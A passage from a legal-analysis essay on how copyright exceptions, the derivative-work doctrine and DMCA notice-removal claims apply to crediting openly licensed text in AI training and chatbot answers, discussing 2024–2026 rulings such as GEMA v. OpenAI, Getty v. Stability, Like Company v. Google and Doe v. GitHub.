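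*Texaco* is limited, though, because the scientists used the copies for much the same purpose as the originals. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the same court held that owners cannot count lost fees from a transformative use as market harm, and Sag applies that principle to AI training. If Stein finds training transformative, it will probably not matter that the licence was free to take. It could matter more for retrieval, where the purpose is often closer to that of the original page and the system already has the address it needs for a link.

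Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) argues that courts should also count damage to the supply of open information as harm, with Wikipedia as the example. Chhabria's approach leaves some room for this argument, because dilution does not depend on outputs that copy the original, but an author would have to show that models trained on the text drew readers or contributors away from it. Alsup's approach leaves almost no room for it. Even a court that accepted the argument might find that readers left because of the facts in the answers, which were always free to use.

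### The EU exception and the opt-out

In the European Union, the answer depends less on a judge's weighing of factors. Directive 2019/790, an EU copyright law, has two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access copy works for any purpose, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material online.

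Neither article makes credit a condition of its mining exception. The omission looks deliberate, because Article 5 of the same directive, on teaching, requires users to name the source and author unless that proves impossible. Britain's exception for non-commercial text and data analysis does require an acknowledgement with the copy, unless that would be impossible.

Two German rulings show how the exceptions work for a dataset. LAION, a nonprofit, compiled links to nearly six billion captioned images. It downloaded the images to check that each matched its caption. One, by the photographer Robert Kneschke, came from a stock agency whose terms prohibited automated access. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that the research exception covered the download, even though companies could also train on the free dataset. The judges suggested in passing that an opt-out in ordinary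 language might count as machine-readable, because software can now understand such sentences.

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court upheld the result in December 2025 but was stricter about opt-outs. It found that both the general exception and the research exception covered the download. It judged whether the opt-out was machine-readable by the technology available in 2021, when LAION made the copy, and found that Kneschke had not shown that software at that time could act on the agency's wording. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Both rulings concern LAION's copying to build its dataset, so they support developers on training only by analogy.

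An attribution condition is a weaker opt-out than the agency's terms. Those terms prohibited automated access, whereas CC BY does not mention mining and gives everyone permission to copy. Article 4 requires an express reservation, and under section 2(a)(2) of CC BY the licence does not apply where a copyright exception does. This weakens any argument that a conditional licence reserves every use outside its conditions. Creative Commons said in 2021 that its licences cannot be read as reservations under Article 4. A NonCommercial licence gives the author a slightly better argument because it withholds permission for commercial use, but it contains the same clause about exceptions.

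Authors can add a separate opt-out, for example in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. For CC BY text, the developer then loses the Article 4 exception but can still rely on the licence, which allows private training copies. The opt-out therefore makes the attribution condition relevant, but the developer must give credit only when sharing something. The opt-out has more force under a NonCommercial licence, because a commercial developer has no licence to rely on. In either case, the opt-out does not stop research covered by Article 3, which does not let authors opt out.

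Both mining exceptions cover copying and extraction, but not showing protected text to the public. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a Munich court also refused to apply them to song lyrics that a model had memorised. A company whose assistant recites part of a fetched CC BY page to European users therefore needs the licence or another exception. The obvious one is the EU's quotation exception, which also requires the company to name the source and author unless that is impossible.

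## Rulings and scholarship on whether models and outputs are derivative works

Copyright exceptions matter only to someone who has copied or adapted a protected work. Training starts by copying works, but it is less clear what remains of them afterwards. A published model or a chat reply can trigger an attribution condition only if it contains some of the author's expression.

A model may contain expression from licensed text as a copy or, in changed form, as a derivative work. Under CC BY-SA, anyone who shares either must give credit, but only a derivative work must also carry the ShareAlike licence. Most public argument is about derivative works, but the courts in Munich and London that examined trained models asked whether the weights were copies.

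### Lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that two of OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that both storing them in the models and reproducing them in answers infringed copyright. The judges compared the answers with the lyrics in the training data and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by coincidence.

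OpenAI argued that its models hold only patterns learned from the whole dataset, but the court considered this irrelevant. It held that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained in the model" and that it did not need to decide exactly how memorisation works (translated by Taylor Wessing, 2025). EU case law already accepts that a reproduction may be perceptible only with technical help, as with a music file that needs a player. The court also declined to hold the users responsible, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models, and the prompts contributed little.

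A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled for the developer in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in Britain, as Tobitt (2025) reported. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy", which UK law forbids importing or dealing in. Judge Joanna Smith rejected this claim, holding that an article cannot be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy.

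The judge accepted expert evidence that Stable Diffusion learns statistics about images and does not store them. The training collection took up about 220 terabytes, some 64,000 times the size of the 3.44-gigabyte weights. The weights are therefore too small to hold every image, but they could hold a few that appeared many times. The judge accepted that such memorisation can happen, but Getty had not alleged it, and no evidence suggested that it had happened with any of Getty's pictures.

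The two rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest. GEMA could show that the model reproduced its lyrics, while Getty had no comparable evidence. An author of openly licensed text would be in GEMA's position if the model reproduced the text in response to a short request, and in Getty's if the text was only one of millions that each shifted the weights slightly.

Both cases went to appeal. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the German case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still described it as under appeal on August 19. In London, Smith let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*), and Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026). Neither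 appeal had been decided by early August 2026, when PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) compared the two cases.

The central question in the London appeal is whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy, according to Burges Salmon. If Getty wins, a model could be an infringing copy in Britain because of how its developer made it, even if its weights contain no copy. Authors who chose CC BY would gain little, because the British test is whether making the article in the UK would have infringed copyright, and CC BY permits private training copies. Authors who chose a NonCommercial licence would have a better argument, because a commercial developer has no permission to make those copies.

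### How reliably a model must reproduce a work

In July 2026 the Munich court applied its reasoning to music in *GEMA v. Suno*, a ruling that Suno can appeal. GEMA's staff gave the Suno generator the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs, without any melody, and asked for music. They needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", but only four for another song. The court still held that the model contained the songs. It compared the weights to MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail, and did not require the outputs to be identical to the originals.

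The number of attempts matters because a language model chooses each token randomly, according to its probabilities. If a model gives each correct token in a 120-word paragraph (about 160 tokens) a probability of 99 percent, it will produce the whole paragraph in about one attempt in five. At 90 percent per token, it would need about 21 million attempts on average. Most people would say the first model contains the paragraph but hesitate over the second, and judges will have to set a threshold somewhere between them.

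In *Suno*, the court also relied on the 176 prompts to decide which right the company had infringed. It rejected the claim that Suno made "Atemlos" available on demand, because a user who may need that many tries cannot get the song at a time of their choosing. It found instead that Suno had communicated the songs to the public, since anyone with an internet connection could use the service. Creative Commons' definition of sharing includes both kinds of act, so a CC BY author would not lose the right to credit because a model reproduced the text only occasionally.

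### Scholars and US authorities on memorised text

In May 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office had taken a position close to the Munich court's, tying the status of the weights to how much protected expression they retain. It added that if the weights do contain such expression, people who copy them later may also infringe, even if they had no part in the training. A website hosting someone else's model would then also be sharing any openly licensed text the model had memorised, and would have to keep the credit attached. US courts do not have to follow the Office's report.

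*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the fullest argument for treating memorised text as a copy. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive the work, directly or "with the aid of a machine". A disk containing a model's weights is a material object, and the software that runs the model is the machine. By Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, a model has memorised a text if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that text from the model.

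On Cooper and Grimmelmann's view, the copying takes place during training and an output only reveals it, so a developer who blocks the model from reciting a passage hides the copy without removing it. Their argument covers only texts that someone can extract from the model, not everything it was trained on. It leaves open whether a defence such as fair use would excuse the copying.

Other scholars, including Guadamuz and Wyczik, reject the idea that weights are copies. One reason is that no part of the file corresponds to the passage. The same numbers help to produce every other sentence the model writes, and the words appear only when someone runs the model on a prompt. On this view, a model's ability to produce a passage does not mean that it contains the passage.

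The piano comparison fails when the user supplies very little. A pianist brings the melody to the piano, but the people who asked ChatGPT for a song gave it only a simple request. Unless the system had searched the web, the words can only have come from the weights, as the Copyright Office reasoned. The comparison works better when the user pastes in half an article and asks the model to continue, or makes thousands of attempts and keeps the best one. Cooper and Grimmelmann have the stronger argument when a model recites text in response to a short, ordinary request.

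American judges have said little about whether a model's weights are copies or derivative works of its training data. In November 2023, at an early stage of *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria dismissed the claim that the Llama models were themselves derivative works of the plaintiffs' books. He called the theory "nonsensical" because nobody could understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books. In August 2024 another California judge, William Orrick, let artists continue a claim that Stable Diffusion contains copies of their pictures. He did not think it mattered at that stage that the model would store the pictures as mathematical representations.

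These rulings are compatible. Chhabria rejected the idea that a model adapts every book in its training data, and Orrick allowed artists to try to prove that a model contains particular works. Together with the Munich ruling, they suggest that an author's best claim is that the weights contain a copy of one identified text.

### Why learning from a text does not make every output derivative

US copyright law defines a derivative work as one "based upon" earlier works, such as a translation, an abridgment, a film version or "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". Read alone, "based upon" could cover everything a language model writes, because every training text helped adjust the weights that each answer depends on.

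Courts have not treated a work as derivative merely because it is based on an earlier one. In *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), a playwright who thought the film *E.T.* had copied her musical argued that this was enough, however different the result. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and required substantial similarity. To apply that test, a court sets aside facts, ideas and stock elements, which nobody owns, and asks whether the remaining similarities show that one work took a substantial amount of the other's expression.

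Without this requirement, copyright would extend to influence. A historian who learned to write from three books would have obligations to their authors for every later chapter. A lentil soup recipe written by a language model would be a derivative work of every novel in the training data, and anyone who shared the recipe would have to credit all the novelists.

Lawyers for authors and artists tried a broad reading of "derivative work" early on. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* argued that they did not have to show any similarity between their books and Llama's outputs, because Meta had copied the books in full for training. Judge Chhabria disagreed and dismissed the claim. Judge Orrick had reached a similar conclusion a few weeks earlier about images from Stable Diffusion. Both judges treated copying during training as a separate question from whether an output infringes.

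Someone accused of copying can usually defend themselves by showing that they wrote something similar without seeing the original. A developer can hardly say this about a text in its training data, which gives authors one advantage. Once an author shows that the text was there and that an output resembles its expression, the developer has to argue about how much of it the output copied, or rely on an exception.

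### Advocate General Szpunar on Gemini's answers

On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the Court of Justice of the EU its first formal advice on generative AI, in *Like Company v. Google*. An Advocate General independently proposes a solution before the judges decide. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate.

Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, says that Google's chatbot Gemini, originally called Bard, reproduced its articles and made them available to the public between June 2023 and May 2024. The company relies on an EU right that lets press publishers control how online services use their publications. This right is separate from copyright, which the company does not claim in the articles. Wikipedia could not rely on the same right because it covers only publications made up mainly of journalism. The opinion is therefore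 relevant to openly licensed text mostly by analogy.

Two of the four questions from the Hungarian court concerned training. In his opinion for the Court of Justice of the EU (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026), Advocate General Szpunar considers both hypothetical and advises the judges not to answer them. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, and he does not regard training as an online use of a press publication. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had also urged caution in its comment on the case and called the facts murky.

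Szpunar answered the training questions anyway, in case the judges want to address them. He concludes that training involves acts of reproduction but that the EU's mining exception generally permits them. He also sees nothing in the three-step test that would narrow the mining exception. That test, a rule from international copyright law, confines exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm its owner. He warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional.

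His discussion of the trained model belongs to the same hypothetical part, so if the judges follow his advice, their ruling will not settle whether weights contain copies. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court decided *GEMA v. OpenAI* without asking the EU court for guidance partly because it expected *Like Company* to clarify the law. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) also predicted that the EU court would address memorisation in *Like Company*. The appeal court in Munich may now have to decide the issue itself or refer its own question to the EU court.

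Szpunar thinks the judges should focus on the answers that Gemini writes from retrieved articles. In his view, the publisher's right protects the article's expression and the investment behind it, but does not give the publisher a monopoly on the news. He proposes that Google can infringe the right in two ways.

The first is unlawful access, such as getting around a paywall. The second is a reply that infringes by reusing the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, although Google may report the facts in the article. If this happens systematically, Google also makes the article available to the public. Szpunar would hold the chatbot's provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or it has not taken credible and effective measures against it.

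A company could meet Szpunar's standard by stopping its chatbot from copying an article's wording, without crediting anyone. An author who wants readers to find the original may be no better off if the chatbot rewords the article and names no source.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that Szpunar does not accept that paraphrasing alone makes a reply lawful. In the opinion, he also rejects Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly allowed chatbots to reuse them. An open licence grants permission on stated conditions, and his view makes it harder for a company to claim that free access gave it a broader permission without those conditions.

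Like Company gave the court the example of a July 2023 article on its site balatonkornyeke.hu, which reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When later asked to summarise the article, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and critics who worried about the dolphins and the environment, none of which was in the article. Szpunar thinks the summary probably does not infringe, because it is unlikely to have copied wording that the article did not contain.

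The invented pool also shows that automatic credit can mislead, since a link to the Hungarian site below that summary would have attributed the pool to reporters who never mentioned it. GEMA made a similar complaint in Munich after ChatGPT attributed altered lyrics to the original songwriters, but the court dismissed that part of the claim. In both disputes, copyright law offered little help against invented material attributed to a real source.

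Competition lawyers have criticised the opinion for other reasons. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with Google, but Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. Volunteers who publish under open licences have even less bargaining power, because they have already given everyone permission and can only insist on its conditions.

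### A passage, a paraphrase and a fact

The American test and Szpunar's differ on the Wikipedia paragraph about the river. If an assistant recites all 120 words, a US court would set aside the date and the cause and find that the description and the memorable comparison remain, so the answer is a copy of protected expression. Whether the company may show it without credit then depends on fair use.

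Szpunar's test is less certain to cover the recited paragraph, because it also depends on whether the reader still needs the original. Someone who reads one paragraph of a long article may well want the rest, but the paragraph replaces the article for a reader who finds everything they wanted in it. Ordinary EU copyright, which covers Wikipedia, does not depend on whether the copy replaces the original. In *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice held that copying as few as 11 words can be a reproduction if they express the author's own intellectual creation.

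Close paraphrase is harder to judge, and early U.S. rulings have depended on the details of each summary. In April 2025, Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over bullet-point summaries that differed from its articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure. In October he let novelists proceed with a claim over ChatGPT's summary of *A Game of Thrones*, because a jury could find that the summary took too much of the plot and characters. In November another New York judge, Colleen McMahon, let news publishers proceed with a claim against the developer Cohere over summaries that allegedly followed their articles closely enough to replace them.

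None of these rulings was final, and the judges had not yet considered fair use. But the rulings suggest that summaries of fiction are riskier for developers than summaries of news or encyclopedia articles. A novelist invents the plot, so even a summary in new words may repeat protected expression. The events in a Wikipedia article are facts, so a summary has less protected expression to repeat.

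A close rewording of the river paragraph could still infringe under the American test. Szpunar would probably reach a similar result for a news article if the borrowed expression remained recognisable and the reader had no reason to open the original. Under either approach, the company has to explain the subject afresh, because replacing every word with a synonym does little to avoid infringement.

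The restated fact is free to use under both tests, even if the answer leaves readers with no reason to visit Wikipedia. Szpunar's remark about readers who no longer need the original applies only to replies that reuse the article's expression. Many of the answers that keep readers from visiting Wikipedia probably only restate facts, and the law of derivative works gives Wikipedia's editors no claim to credit for those answers.

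### The chardet rewrite

A dispute in March 2026 over chardet, a widely used Python library that detects a text file's character encoding, raised the same issues for code. Mark Pilgrim wrote the original and released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL), which works somewhat like ShareAlike in that anyone who distributes a modified version must keep it under that licence. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for many years, used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite it from scratch and released the result as version 7.0 under the much looser MIT licence.

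Pilgrim argued on the project's public issue page that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because he knew the old code well and adding a code generator gave him no new rights. Programmers who want to copy what a program does without copying its code often use a "clean room". One team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the code works only from the specification.

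Blanchard agreed that he had not separated the work in this way, but argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that the new code does not copy the old. He had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code. He then compared the versions with JPlag, a source-code plagiarism detector. No file in version 7.0 was more than about 1.3 percent similar to a file in the previous version.

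Blanchard has a good case under the substantial similarity test. He knew the old code, so he could have copied it. Claude may also have had access, since the old code had been public for years and may well have been in its training data. But access alone does not show that the new code took protected expression. If it took none, version 7.0 is not a derivative work and the LGPL does not apply to it.

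JPlag's figure does not settle this alone, because American courts also compare how programs are organised above the level of individual lines, after setting aside the parts dictated by efficiency or compatibility. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit used this method to clear a program that Altai had rewritten after learning that an employee had copied code into the earlier version. The programmers who rewrote it had not worked on the earlier version. The rewrite by Blanchard and Claude had no such separation, so a court would have to rely on comparing the code itself.

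Pilgrim's objection was partly about fairness. Version 7.0 kept the library's name and interface, so users could switch without changing their programs, and it benefited from the reputation that Pilgrim and later contributors had built. Copyright protects none of this directly. If AI makes rewriting easy, people can avoid the conditions of an open licence on software or an encyclopedia article without breaking them, as long as they make sure the new version is different.

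### What a derivative model would mean for credit and ShareAlike

If a court nevertheless held that a model is a derivative work of the openly licensed texts in its training data, the developer's attribution duties would depend on which texts the court found the model had adapted. If these were only the texts the model had memorised, the developer would have to identify them and credit their authors. The developer would have to credit the author of every text in the dataset if the model had adapted them all, and the only practical way to do that would be to link to the dataset.

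ShareAlike would cause much more trouble, because it does not allow added restrictions. Meta's Llama licence bans certain uses and requires very large companies to get separate permission. Meta could not keep those terms on a model that was an adaptation of Wikipedia. If the training data also contained CC BY-NC-SA text, that licence would conflict with Wikipedia's CC BY-SA licence, and Meta could not lawfully publish the model without an exception.

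For many people who choose ShareAlike, these duties would fall on the wrong developers. A university group that published its model for anyone to download would have to give credit and apply the licence to the weights, while a company that sells only access to its model's answers would have neither duty for its weights, because it does not share them. This would give developers a reason to keep their models closed, although ShareAlike is meant to keep adaptations open.

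Treating memorised passages as copies avoids most of this. A published model that contains some Wikipedia paragraphs in retrievable form would then resemble an anthology, whose publisher must credit the paragraphs but need not apply ShareAlike to the rest of the book. The Munich court's comparison with MP3 and JPEG files lends support to this view, because CC BY-SA does not treat a change of format alone as an adaptation. The anthology comparison is imperfect, since a developer cannot remove one paragraph from the weights the way a publisher can remove a chapter from a book.

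Even if a model were a derivative work, an output would be derivative only if it contained protected expression from a particular text. Someone who used a CC BY-SA model to write a job application would not have to license the application under CC BY-SA or credit Wikipedia's editors. If the application repeated a Wikipedia paragraph, the applicant would have to give credit for that paragraph, whether or not the model was a derivative work.

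A developer who wants to avoid these obligations can try to keep the model from memorising particular texts, for instance by removing duplicates before training. Filtering recited passages out of the model's answers also works if the company keeps the weights private. It does less if the weights are published, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

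## Rulings on missing credit and broken licence terms

When an assistant repeats an author's openly licensed text without naming them, and no copyright exception seems to excuse it, the author has three main possible claims under US law: copyright infringement, removal of copyright management information (the names, notices and licence terms attached to a work) and breach of contract. Many other countries also give authors a personal right to be named. People who sued AI companies over missing credit have mostly relied on the removal claim, and two federal appeals courts ruled on it in late 2026.

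### When missing credit is infringement

The leading US case on attribution terms, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), concerned free software for programming the chips inside model trains. Volunteers led by Robert Jacobsen wrote the software and published it under the Artistic License, which let people copy and modify the files provided that they met certain terms, such as describing their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes.

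The trial judge thought Katzer had at most broken a contract. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed, because it read the attribution terms as conditions of the permission to copy. Someone who copies without meeting a condition has no permission and infringes copyright, whereas someone who breaks a promise, which lawyers call a covenant, still has permission to copy. Suppose a photographer lets a magazine print a picture on condition that her name appears beside it, and the magazine also promises to send her two free copies. The magazine infringes her copyright if it leaves out her name, but if it forgets the free copies, it only owes her those copies under the contract.

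The difference matters to people who give their work away, because they can rarely show that a broken promise cost them money, whereas a copyright owner can ask a judge to stop the copying. Even so, the trial judge later refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction because he had not proved any harm. Katzer settled in 2010 for $100,000.

CC BY and the MIT licence both make their permission subject to conditions, so they fit the reasoning in *Jacobsen*. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit added that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the breach involves something copyright controls. It treated World of Warcraft's ban on automated play as a contractual promise, so breaking the ban was not in itself copyright infringement. Distributing an uncredited copy to the public should meet the court's test for infringement.

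In 2024 the Fourth Circuit also sided with a photographer who had used a Creative Commons licence. Larry Philpot had put a picture of the musician Ted Nugent on Wikimedia Commons under CC BY, and a news site used it in a list article without crediting him. The court held that this was not fair use. But the site had used the picture for much the same purpose as Philpot, so the ruling gives little guidance on training a model.

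An author who sues an AI company for infringement must show that the output repeats protected expression and then overcome a fair use defense. Americans must also register the copyright before they sue. They can usually claim statutory damages, which require no proof of loss, only if they registered before the infringement began, and few people register a Wikipedia edit or a small software library.

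### A separate law against removing notices

Congress offered a way around some of these difficulties in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA). Section 1202(b) prohibits intentionally removing or altering copyright management information without authority, and distributing works while knowing that it has been removed. Courts have generally not required copyright registration for these claims. Damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a company that stripped the notices from a million files could in theory owe billions.

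The law also requires proof that the defendant knew, or in a civil case had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement" (Contreras, 2026). Someone who deletes a byline by accident has not broken this law, and on most readings neither has someone whose deletion could not help anyone infringe.

Section 1202(b) also imposes no general duty to credit authors. It covers removal, and a language model that reproduces a program without its licence notice may never have been given a notice to remove.

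### The programmers' case against GitHub

*Doe v. GitHub* tested whether leaving out a notice counts as removing it. Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan (2024) recount in *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight* that two anonymous developers first sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in November 2022. Others later joined them. GitHub's Copilot tool uses a version of OpenAI's Codex model to write code from a programmer's prompt. According to the complaint, the training data included every public repository on GitHub, the world's largest site for sharing open-source code.

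The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without the names, notices and licence terms they had published with it. They did not sue for copyright infringement, which avoided a direct dispute over fair use. They brought many other claims, including fraud and false designation of origin. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of those in May 2023, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*.

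Tigar then dismissed the section 1202(b) claim in January 2024 because the examples of Copilot's output were not identical to the programmers' code. After the programmers amended their complaint, he dismissed the claim again in a ruling he unsealed that July. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, GitHub Beat Digital Copyright Claims From Programmers* (2024) reports that he let them keep pursuing claims that the companies had violated open-source licences.

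The word "identical" does not appear in section 1202(b). Tigar took the requirement from earlier trial court rulings, including one from 2020 in which a Los Angeles judge rejected a jeweller's claim because a rival's rings were similar but not the same. A Texas judge refused to add the requirement in 2023. With trial judges divided, Tigar allowed an immediate appeal in September 2024. Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the question on appeal as one of the first about AI to reach an appeals court this way.

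### The arguments on appeal

The programmers told the Ninth Circuit that the DMCA does not require an identical copy, and that their case would meet such a requirement anyway because the companies had removed notices from exact copies of the code and trained on them (Mealey's, *Coders Push Back On DMCA Identicality Ruling In AI Case*, 2025). The case page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI lawsuits, lists the Authors Guild and several publishers' associations among the programmers' supporters. Writers and publishers had good reason to worry about Tigar's rule, because someone could delete the byline from an article, change a few sentences and escape liability because the result was no longer identical.

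Other groups that favour open sharing backed the companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge filed a joint brief urging the court not to turn the DMCA into a new right of attribution (EFF, 2025). Authors Alliance (2025), which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely, distinguished between deleting a notice from a copy and failing to add one to a new adaptation. It argued that the legislative history and most lower court rulings supported this distinction, that ignoring it would encourage frivolous lawsuits, and that section 1202(b) should not reach clearly lawful uses.

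That last argument matters outside AI. Copyright law allows a reviewer to quote a paragraph, and the reviewer may well leave out the copyright notice. If every omission counted as removal, the reviewer could face a claim for thousands of dollars over a lawful quotation. The claimant would still have to show that the reviewer had reason to expect the omission to help someone infringe.

Microsoft and OpenAI also argued that the programmers lacked standing, which requires a plaintiff in federal court to have suffered a real injury or face a substantial risk of one. Weld (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Ask 9th Circ. To Toss Coders' DMCA Claims*, reports their argument that the injuries were only hypothetical. At the hearing in February 2026, the judges questioned how likely the models were to infringe, according to Courthouse News.

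### What the Ninth Circuit decided

In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, the court ruled for the companies on September 16, 2026. Miller (2026) wrote for the panel that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without credit. But they had not shown that Copilot removes notices from their code. By their own description, it predicts code from statistical patterns, and the panel concluded that it creates new works that never contained the notices.

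The ruling replaces Tigar's question about identical copies with a requirement that the plaintiff allege that someone removed or altered the information on a copy of an existing work. Alleging that a similar work lacks the information is not enough. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade group that supported the companies, acknowledges that similarity can be circumstantial evidence of removal and that AI-generated code can still lead to liability.

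The new rule helps authors when a person disguises copied code, but hurts them when a model reproduces it exactly. If a person downloads a program, deletes its licence notice, renames the variables and publishes it, the renaming should no longer easily defeat the author's claim. If Copilot writes out the same program word for word from its weights, the author loses despite the exact match, unless there is evidence that someone removed the notice from an existing copy. People who publish open code are worried about the second situation.

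Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the ruling on EFF's behalf as a win for internet users and programmers. The panel's reading fits the words "remove or alter" better than the programmers' reading does. But calling a program the model recites a new work is in tension with the view of the Munich court and the U.S. Copyright Office that memorised text can exist in the weights as a copy. A future plaintiff could plead that the weights contain a copy of the code, but would still have to explain when the notice disappeared, most likely before or during training.

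The programmers had made an argument about training, but Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that they had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue it. The panel treated the argument as forfeited without deciding whether it was right, so other authors can still raise it in the Ninth Circuit. The programmers have until December 15 to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, or longer if they get an extension or asked the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing.

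The ruling may also matter less for retrieval. An assistant that fetches a web page often starts with a copy that includes the author's name. If the software deletes the name and shows the user the text, the author has a much better argument that it removed the information from an existing copy. The author would still have to prove intent and the connection to infringement.

### Names removed before training

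In February 2024, The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet based their cases against OpenAI on the argument that the programmers forfeited. They accused the company of removing author and copyright information from articles used to train ChatGPT. Law360's *Raw Story Media, Inc. et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al* calls the complaints nearly identical. OpenAI had described using two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to extract the main text of web pages for an earlier model. Such programs often discard the byline along with the menus and footers.

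Two judges in the same New York court ruled differently on these complaints in November 2024. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit by Raw Story and AlterNet for lack of standing. She thought that ChatGPT was unlikely to repeat one of their articles and that their real complaint was about OpenAI using the articles without paying. Judge Jed Rakoff let The Intercept proceed with its claim that OpenAI had removed copyright information from its articles, but dismissed its claims against Microsoft.

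Raw Story and AlterNet appealed. At the hearing in March 2026, a judge expressed surprise when OpenAI's lawyer could not explain whether its system had duplicated the articles while allegedly removing the information (Keller, 2026, *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance*). On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit revived the case and ordered the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint. In its own report on the ruling, Raw Story (2026) says the court accepted that extracting the text involved unauthorised reproduction, a harm that courts have long recognised.

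A US appeals court voted 2–1 to revive Raw Story's copyright case against OpenAI (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Judge Richard Wesley, writing for the majority, left "for another day" whether removing copyright management information is an injury by itself. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had kept their names attached. The court did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law.

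That reasoning helps a newspaper more than a CC BY author. The majority found an injury in the unauthorised copy that OpenAI allegedly made while extracting the text. CC BY authorises private copies, so its authors' claims may depend on the question the court left open. They have a better answer to Jacobs, though, because a missing name deprives them of the main thing they asked for in return. Programmers who use the MIT licence may also be able to rely on the majority's reasoning, because on a strict reading of the licence even a private copy must keep the notice.

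CC BY also complicates claims under section 1202(b), which covers only removal without authority. The licence does not require anyone to keep the author's name on a private copy, so a developer could argue that the author had authorised its removal, as long as the developer restored the name before sharing the text.

Another obstacle is that the removal of copyright information must be connected to infringement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors alleged that Meta had stripped this information from their books partly to hide what it had trained on. Judge Vince Chhabria at first let the claim proceed. In June 2025 he ruled for Meta, because he had just held that its training was fair use, and removing the information could not conceal an infringement that had not occurred. On this view, an author who loses on fair use will usually also lose the claim about removed notices. An author might still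 argue that removal during training conceals later infringement in the model's answers, but would need evidence that the model produces infringing answers.

Other trial rulings have depended on how well the complaint described the removal of copyright information. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the publisher Ziff Davis's removal claim against OpenAI to proceed past an early motion to dismiss, as Sookman reports in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*. A California judge dismissed a 3D artist's suit against Meta over copyright information removed from training images, but allowed the artist to amend it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. Developers' data-cleaning scripts are likely to be important evidence in these cases, because it is easier to prove that a line of code deletes copyright notices than to prove what happens inside a model's weights.

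### Suing on the licence as a contract

The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* still have two contract claims against the companies. These claims don't require proof that anyone removed a notice. If using the code created a contract, and that contract required a notice with each substantial copy, the programmers can argue that the companies broke it when Copilot left the notice out.

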